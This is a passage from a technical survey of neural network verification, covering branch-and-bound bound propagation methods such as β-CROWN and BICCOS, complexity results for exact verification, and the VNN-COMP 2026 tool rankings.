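Setting δ to 0 forces y = 0, and setting it to 1 forces y = z, so the encoding is exact. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and then branches on the δ variables. The relaxed program is the triangle relaxation in another form. Multiplying the third constraint by −l and the fourth by u, then adding them, cancels δ and leaves y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the triangle's upper line. The solver therefore starts from the same bound of 3 on region A.

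### β-CROWN: making bounds use the splits

Linear programs handle splits easily because fixing a neuron as active just adds the constraint z ≥ 0. But they are slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). CROWN is fast and runs well on GPUs, but it minimises its final linear function over the whole input region, including inputs that the splits have ruled out.

This can leave the search unable to prove a true property. Suppose the task is to prove that m stays below 3 on region A, where its true maximum is 2.5. CROWN's first bound is 4.5, so the search splits both neurons. When both are active, m equals 2.5 − 2·x1. Over the whole square, this expression still reaches 4.5 at x1 = −1, although no input on that edge activates both neurons. The bound is still too high to prove the property, and there is no neuron left to split.

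Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to move a constraint into the function being optimised. In the stuck case, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, so adding nonnegative multiples of them can only raise an upper bound on m:

m ≤ 2.5 − 2·x1 + β1·(x1 + x2) + β2·(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel, leaving m ≤ 2.5. In deeper networks, β-CROWN adds such a term for each split neuron as it substitutes back towards the input. It uses gradients to improve the multipliers and α-CROWN's slopes together. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop improving them at any time. If the bounds on individual neurons stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with split constraints. If the bound improves without limit, the case contains no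 inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN combined with ReLU splitting is complete, which plain CROWN with splitting is not.

They tested it on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table shows results for the Base network. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, estimates the benefit of each split with a formula that is quick to compute. FSB uses that formula to select the best candidates, computes bounds for each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. FSB was part of the verifier BaDNB in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021).

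| Method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver with Planet's bounds | 2,850 s | – | 68% |
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The method based on linear programs processed about one branch every two seconds, and β-CROWN roughly 2,000 per second. Part of this difference comes from hardware, since β-CROWN ran on a GPU and several of the other figures come from earlier papers. The methods in the last two rows use the same bounds and differ only in how they choose which neuron to split. FSB needed fewer than half as many branches as BaBSR.

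### Learning from closed cases

β-CROWN still timed out on some problems that an ordinary mixed-integer solver could finish quickly, sometimes without branching at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, put this down to the solver's cutting planes, which can link neurons in any layers, as well as the δ variables. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. A mixed-integer solver with its branching switched off produces cuts on the CPU while the GPU works through the branches. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in a benchmark called oval20, and took less than five seconds on average.

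On larger networks, the solver may not produce a single cut before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoided this with BICCOS, which gets its cuts from the search itself. If a case closes with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive, no counterexample can have both inactive, so every counterexample satisfies

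δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, a BICCOS cut may exclude real inputs, but only ones that the search has already proved safe.

A new cut often doesn't help the rest of the search that produced it. On region A, closing the case with the first neuron inactive gives δ1 ≥ 1, but the only remaining case already has δ1 = 1. BICCOS therefore begins with several shallow searches that split different neurons first. A second search, starting with the other neuron, immediately closes the case where that neuron is inactive and gives δ2 ≥ 1. Together, the two cuts force both neurons to be active. The sum is then 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the proof is finished.

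A cut with fewer neurons excludes more combinations, so BICCOS also drops neurons from a cut if they seem to have contributed little to closing a case, then checks that the case still closes without them. On one CIFAR-10 network, BICCOS verified 54.5% of images and GCP-CROWN verified 49%, while an attack showed that at most 65% could be verified. On each of two sets of 200 problems with much larger image classifiers, BICCOS solved five or six more than either β-CROWN or GCP-CROWN.

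The cut δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1 means the same as the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active", which is what an SMT solver would learn from the same dead end. NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), learns clauses of this kind. A SAT solver chooses the neurons' states, as in Planet. The theory solver combines linear programming with an abstraction that bounds the neurons, and can also infer the states of further neurons. NeuralSAT sometimes restarts, which lets it try neurons in a different order and learn better clauses on hard problems. VeriStable, from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), builds on NeuralSAT's design.

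### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the region that remains

Each split could tighten the bounds on every hidden neuron, but recomputing them all takes time. Implementations of β-CROWN usually computed these bounds once at the start and then improved only the final bound on m. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) refreshes the hidden-neuron bounds with less computation by reusing linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

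On region A, the first pass of bound propagation gives m ≥ 0.5 − x1. This certifies every input with x1 below 0.5, but not the whole region, so the verifier can clip the box to 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. The proof then continues as in Planet and reaches y1 + y2 ≤ 2.4 without splitting a neuron. Neuron splits give similar inequalities, because fixing a neuron as active or inactive limits which inputs can belong to that case.

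In relaxed clipping, the verifier shrinks the box one coordinate at a time with a simple formula, then re-evaluates the stored bounds on the smaller box. In complete clipping, it bounds each selected neuron over only the inputs that satisfy the inequalities. With one inequality, this means finding the best value of one multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy.

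The table shows the results with input splitting. Times are totals over the problems each version verified, and those numbers barely changed.

| Benchmark | Subproblems: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million | 92 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
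| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the controller benchmark but reduced the running time by only about a quarter, and it made verification much slower on the last benchmark. So the number of subproblems can be a misleading measure of progress. The extra computation was worthwhile on a harder task, proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

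### Other activations and zonotope-based tools

Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes it linear on both sides, but a sigmoid or sine stays curved wherever it is split, so the verifier has to choose where to split as well as which neuron to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines bounding the curve from above and below on the two sides. It computes the best split points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table, so choosing one during the search is fast. The method also covers operations with two inputs, such as the multiplications in transformers. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, it raised the share of verified problems from 4% to 60%.

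Verifiers built on zonotopes have also added exact search. Urban and Miné describe an early example, RefineZono, which passes its zonotope bounds to a mixed-integer solver when the zonotopes alone can't settle a property. It was faster than the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify on an MNIST network with 150 neurons. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes PyRAT, which combines several zonotope domains with branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, and is complete for ReLU networks.

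CORA, another zonotope tool, splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It also repeatedly narrows the input region to a set that encloses any unsafe inputs, an idea close to clipping. In *Out of the Shadows* (2025), this cut the average number of ACAS Xu subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, but the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces descriptions of current tools that show how far the methods have merged. α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and GenBaB, and for smaller networks it can also pass α-CROWN's bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Vibecheck, a newer tool built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, combines zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slopes, mixed-integer programming and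 GPU-based branch and bound.

### Looking further ahead before splitting

The choice of which neuron to split matters most near the start of the search, because a poor choice there duplicates work in every later branch. FSB tests each candidate by simulating one split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou et al., 2026) simulates two levels of splits for each candidate, but only during the first five levels or rounds of the search, and then returns to the tool's usual rule.

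Marabou simulated splits on ten candidate neurons at a time. If a split lets bound propagation fix *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), which favours balanced splits. Fixing five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while fixing nine and one scores 0.8. If a simulated split shows that another neuron is active on both sides, that neuron must be active throughout the whole problem, so Marabou can fix it permanently.

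The largest gain was on NAP, a benchmark whose properties concern patterns of active neurons. With BaBSR as the usual rule for choosing neurons, Marabou solved 30 of the 235 problems without lookahead and 47 with it, a 57% increase. Over all six benchmarks, lookahead raised the number solved by only 3%, from 1,192 to 1,228 of 2,355 problems. With Marabou's own rule, the number rose from 1,174 to 1,201. When Davis and colleagues varied the settings, the NAP result ranged from 36 to 47 with no clear trend as the depth increased, so part of the 57% gain may be due to a lucky choice of settings.

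The lookahead implementation in α,β-CROWN scored 15 candidate splits by how much each improved the bounds. It left out the step that fixes neurons permanently, because tightening one neuron's range can change CROWN's choice of lines and loosen other bounds. Across six image classifiers, lookahead solved 619 problems and FSB alone solved 617. On properties that needed branch and bound to prove, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the network.

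Lookahead helps only when the search is long enough for it to save more time than it adds. In Marabou, it increased the time for one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but cut the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

### What happens when time runs out

If a complete verifier runs out of time with cases still open and no counterexample found, it must return "unknown", as an incomplete verifier would.

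An unfinished search still gives a valid bound, because every input belongs to either a closed case or an open one. If the search on region A stops after the first split, the two cases have bounds of 2 and 3 on y1 + y2. The larger bound holds for the whole region, so m is at least −0.5. This is no better than the bound before the split, because one difficult case can keep the overall bound from improving even when all the others have closed.

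Wang and colleagues showed that a search with a time limit can still be a strong incomplete verifier. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of 200 images in an average of 21 seconds each. A semidefinite method verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. On another MNIST network, with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN verified 16% of 1,000 images, PRIMA, which uses constraints on groups of neurons, verified 51%, and β-CROWN verified 69.9%. Here β-CROWN also used a mixed-integer solver to tighten some neuron bounds before branching. An attack showed that no verifier could certify more than 84.2%, so β-CROWN left about 14% of the images with neither a certificate nor a counterexample.

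## Worst-case hardness of exact verification

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which Katz and colleagues proved by turning logical formulas into networks. Better bounds and search rules keep reducing the number of problems on which complete verifiers time out, but the NP-completeness result is a strong reason to think that timeouts will never disappear entirely.

### From a formula to a network

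An instance of the problem consists of a ReLU network with rational weights and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfying the input inequalities produces an output satisfying the output inequalities. In a robustness query, the output inequalities describe a wrong label, so "yes" means that a counterexample exists.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the input. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

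3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. Its formulas consist of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network called gadgets can do the logic:

- **Negation:** replace b with 1 − b.
- **Clause:** add the three values and compute y = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum). This gives 0 if all three are 0. If one or more are 1, it gives exactly 1.
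- **Conjunction:** add the y values of all the clauses and require the total to equal the number of clauses.

For the clause above, y = 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). Here y is 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven assignments.

A network's inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is ½, the three values in any clause add up to 1.5, so y is 1 and every formula looks satisfiable. The construction therefore needs another gadget to restrict each input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a small ε, intending to allow only values of x near 0 or 1.

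Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this gadget doesn't work. At x = ½ it outputs 0, which is within the permitted range, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A later version of the Reluplex paper also repaired the gadget, in a different way, so the theorem stands. The 2025 verification competition, on which Kaulen and colleagues report, included a benchmark called SAT ReLU that uses this kind of encoding.

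Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate, since running the network on it is quick. But they had not shown that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are active. Once these are fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming can find a counterexample in polynomial time if that combination has one. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with few digits, so this also fills the original gap.

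A robustness certificate proves that the answer to "does an adversarial example exist?" is "no", but problems in NP are only guaranteed to have short proofs for "yes" answers. Unless every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof, which most researchers doubt, some robust networks have no short certificate in any format that a computer can check quickly.

### Very simple networks are already hard

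Sälzer and Lange then proved that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. For the example clause, their network computes

g = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(b − a − c),

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, g is at most 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the clause is true. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, and the value to reach is n/2.

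The same network shows that local robustness is hard to verify. The allowed inputs form a max-norm ball of radius ½ around the point where every variable is ½. If the margin is defined as n/2 − g, it equals n/2 at that center and stays positive throughout the ball exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

The problem also remains NP-hard when each weight and bias can only be 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. But Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with at most a fixed number of ReLUs, because a verifier can try every combination of active and inactive neurons.

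### Approximate radii and Lipschitz constants

Even approximating the maximal safe radius to within a guaranteed factor is hard, at least for the ℓ1 norm. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor better than roughly ln n on every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, although the theorem describes how the factor grows with n and doesn't set a limit for any particular size. The proof encodes set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list.

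Actual bounds can be much closer than this. In the same paper, Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, which on small networks came within a factor of two or three of the exact max-norm radii that Reluplex found.

The Lipschitz method has the same difficulty. Comparing the slopes for every combination of active neurons gave the exact constant for the running example, but large networks have too many combinations to compare. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Euclidean constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the constant is hard for the ℓ1 and max norms. If d is the size of the network's description, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1 − c) for any c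 above 0, so the error can grow almost in proportion to d.

Jordan and Dimakis's theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case and is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports. Without it, the theorem no longer follows as stated, but results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. One such result partly overlaps with the theorem. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

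A Lipschitz certificate is therefore quick to compute only because it replaces the exact constant with an upper bound, which makes it a relaxation like the triangle or the zonotope. Each weight matrix stretches some direction the most. Scaman and Virmaux explain that the product of layer norms, one such bound, is exact only if the ReLUs between two layers turn that direction into the one that the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised case where these directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than the others, they found that each layer of ReLUs multiplies the overestimate by at least about π. With five weight matrices, the product is too large by a factor of roughly 100.

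Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact ℓ1 or max-norm Lipschitz constant with a mixed-integer program. It can take exponential time, but it gives a valid upper bound if stopped early. Even an exact constant doesn't provide a complete verifier. In the running example network, the exact Euclidean constant failed to certify box C.

### Few inputs or few layers

Many control networks have only a few inputs, which limits the number of affine pieces a verifier must check, but the limit can still be too high for exact verification to be practical. A network with d inputs and at most n neurons in each of h hidden layers has at most on the order of n^(hd) pieces. A verifier could list them and solve a linear program on each, which takes polynomial time if d and h are fixed. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is about 10^51 pieces,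 which is far below the 2^300 ≈ 10^90 combinations of neuron states but still far too many to check.

A much better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent. Its running time could grow very fast with d, but only through a factor multiplying a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is unlikely to be one of them, even with a single hidden layer. Each additional layer makes the problem hard for a higher level of the W-hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose hardest problems are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. If depth can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with just one input.

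The result for one hidden layer implies that checking whether one zonotope contains another is also unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the dimension. For a weight vector w, ReLU(w·x) is the largest value of v·x over all v on the segment from 0 to w. A sum of such terms is the largest value of v·x over the zonotope formed by adding the segments. A network without biases is therefore a difference of two such maxima, one over a zonotope P from the neurons with positive output weights and one over a zonotope Q from the rest. Its output is positive for some x exactly when P is not contained in Q.

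Some related questions are easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a ReLU layer always sends different inputs to different outputs is hard in general but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that this tractability does not extend to deeper networks. They also showed that the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant, though hard to compute in general, can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks, whose output is by design a convex function of the input.

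Froese and colleagues also proved, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis, that listing the affine pieces is essentially the best possible method. If the announced disproof of that hypothesis is correct, faster algorithms may exist. The W-hierarchy results rest on a weaker assumption, which the disproof would not by itself refute.

### Smooth activations, uncertain weights and transformers

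It is unclear whether any algorithm could always verify sigmoid networks exactly, however long it ran. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, linked this to a question Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which was still open when they wrote. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function.

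Such an algorithm could verify sigmoid networks, because y = sigmoid(x) means the same as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x. Isac and colleagues also proved the converse for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

With NLReLU activations, a verification query can express logarithms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the query can also express multiplication, and with it everything else needed to settle Tarski's question. This argument depends on NLReLU, so verification might not be equivalent to Tarski's question for networks with only sigmoid and tanh.

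The problem becomes much more manageable if the verifier may count an output within ε of the unsafe range as unsafe. It is then NP-complete for sigmoid as well as ReLU networks.

Uncertainty in the weights makes verification hard even without activation functions. With fixed weights, such a network is affine and can be verified with a linear program. If the weights can vary within tolerances, the output contains products of unknown weights from different layers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, however tight the tolerances are, verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

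Transformers add a difficulty because their inputs can be of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that, for a class of encoders common in theoretical work, no algorithm can always decide whether a transformer that classifies sequences accepts at least one input. These encoders use hardmax attention, in which each position attends only to its highest-scoring positions. The proof encodes an undecidable tiling problem.

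The question becomes decidable if the user sets a maximum length. It is NP-complete if the full length counts toward the problem's size, and NEXPTIME-complete if only the digits needed to write the length count. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real systems use, also makes the question decidable without a length limit, but the question remains NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can represent positions in any way. These results do not rule out incomplete methods, and the undecidability does not apply to a robustness query about one text of fixed length.

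### What hardness implies for trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow. The proofs use weights that encode a formula, and they give no reason to expect training to produce similar weights.

Small random changes to a network's weights do not guarantee that exact verification becomes easy, even though they could destroy exact coincidences that make some networks hard to verify. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, no complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) changes every weight and bias. This already holds for networks with one hidden layer. By contrast, the simplex method can take exponential time on contrived problems but runs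 in polynomial time on average after random noise has changed every coefficient slightly.

The proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian encodes a formula with m clauses so that the network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The largest outputs for the two kinds then differ by at least m/30. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8) it is too small to close this gap, so the correct answer stays the same. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

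The polynomial-time result for a fixed number of ReLUs suggests that a query is easy when few neurons are unstable. Only unstable neurons need splitting, so if there are k of them, a verifier has to solve at most 2^k linear programs, however large the network is. Ten unstable neurons require at most 1,024 linear programs, while 300 could require about 10^90. The same trained network can therefore be easy to verify on a small region and impractical to verify on a larger one.

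## How large a network the tools can verify

Size is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify a network, because the difficulty also depends on the input region and on how the network was trained. A claim that a verifier scales to some network can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the analysis finishes, even if its bounds are too loose to prove anything. A stronger one is that the verifier proves the property over a region large enough to be useful. The strongest is that it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample.

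The MetaRoom benchmark, included in Ladner and colleagues' report on the VNN-COMP 2026 competition, shows why the size of the region matters. Its image classifiers have up to 7.4 million parameters (weights and biases), and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems. But each problem covers only a tiny camera movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

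### What makes a problem expensive

The number of unstable neurons can rise without any change in what the network computes. On region B of the running network, z = x1 + x2 ranges over [1, 5], so ReLU(z) is always active. The expression

ReLU(3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z))

has the same value as ReLU(z) for every z, but both of its inner neurons are unstable on B. Suppose we rewrite both hidden neurons this way. Linear bound propagation used to give the exact upper bound on m, −1.5. Now it gives −0.5 with the best slopes. With slope 1, which CROWN uses for ties, it gives 1.5 and the certificate fails.

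ReluSplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks, also rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. Some of its 120 problems use the original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120, and PyRAT settled 94.

Input splitting can make it practical to verify a very large network if it has few inputs. One benchmark contains networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and several tools settled all 32 of its problems. But having few inputs doesn't help much if the region is wide and the property holds by only a small margin. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, tools must check whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a range of states. The network has six inputs and only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs, and no other tool proved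 any.

Loose bounds also get worse with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced linear bounds with boxes in parts of several small networks to save memory. This moved the final bounds by 2.5 to 5.6 with four layers of 256 neurons, and by 750 or more with six layers.

The effect of training shows in six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained for verification and contributed to the competition. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images.

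| Dataset and max-norm radius | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, there were fewer timeouts at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger region is normally harder to verify. This is probably because each network was trained for its own radius, and training for a larger one leaves fewer unstable neurons. Widening the network roughly doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255.

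### The rules and scores of VNN-COMP 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose between a machine with 64 virtual processors and one with a GPU. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which normally had to total no more than six hours.

Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect answer, and received nothing for a timeout. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These benchmarks contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks.

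Several tools in the table use star sets. A star set is like a zonotope, except that its noise terms must also satisfy linear inequalities, which lets it represent the result of cutting a shape along a plane.

| Tool | Main method | Score | Reported as proved | Counterexamples | Scored as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, splitting | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Zonotopes, linear bounds, splitting | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
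| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, splitting | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | Star sets | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
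| ACT | Abstraction, splitting | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | Boxes, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Some answers in the fourth column are not certificates. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples, which its author acknowledges is unsound. NNV and n2v can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Agate scored 0 because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

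The extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 problems. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, but 154 of its answers were counterexamples, which provide little evidence of how well proofs scale.

Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, did not exist yet. PyRAT's move ahead of NeuralSAT in 2026 is weak evidence about their methods, because PyRAT switched from a CPU machine to a GPU machine between the two competitions, while both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT also scored 0 on two benchmarks that year because of penalties, and would otherwise have finished ahead of PyRAT.

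Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools in both years combined linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. The two lowest-ranked tools with a nonzero score, nnenum and SobolBox, ran without a GPU. However, the teams tuned their own tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what a well-tuned tool can do on these problems than of how it would perform on an unfamiliar network.

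### What stayed unsolved

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular-track problems. Nearly a third of those problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small networks, and without it the share is 91%. On 13 of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled everything. Of the 209 problems that remained, 190 came from just five benchmarks: 77 from vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from a set of fully connected image classifiers, 23 from TinyImageNet and 22 from Kaulen's certifiably trained networks.

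The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks. Where the limits varied between problems, the table gives an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
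| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Fully connected classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

ACAS Xu is the best measure of progress because the networks and properties are the ones Katz and colleagues used in 2017. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 problems within the time limit of just under two minutes. Reluplex took hours per network on average for property 1, but PyRAT proved it on all 45 networks in less than three seconds each. Some of this gain comes from GPUs, but much comes from better search. SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then α-CROWN without splitting, settled only half of the problems.

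α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel changes, most neurons in the early layers vary little or not at all, so the verifier has far less to do than the size of the network suggests. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbations, so the result does not show that VGG-16 is robust at a useful radius.

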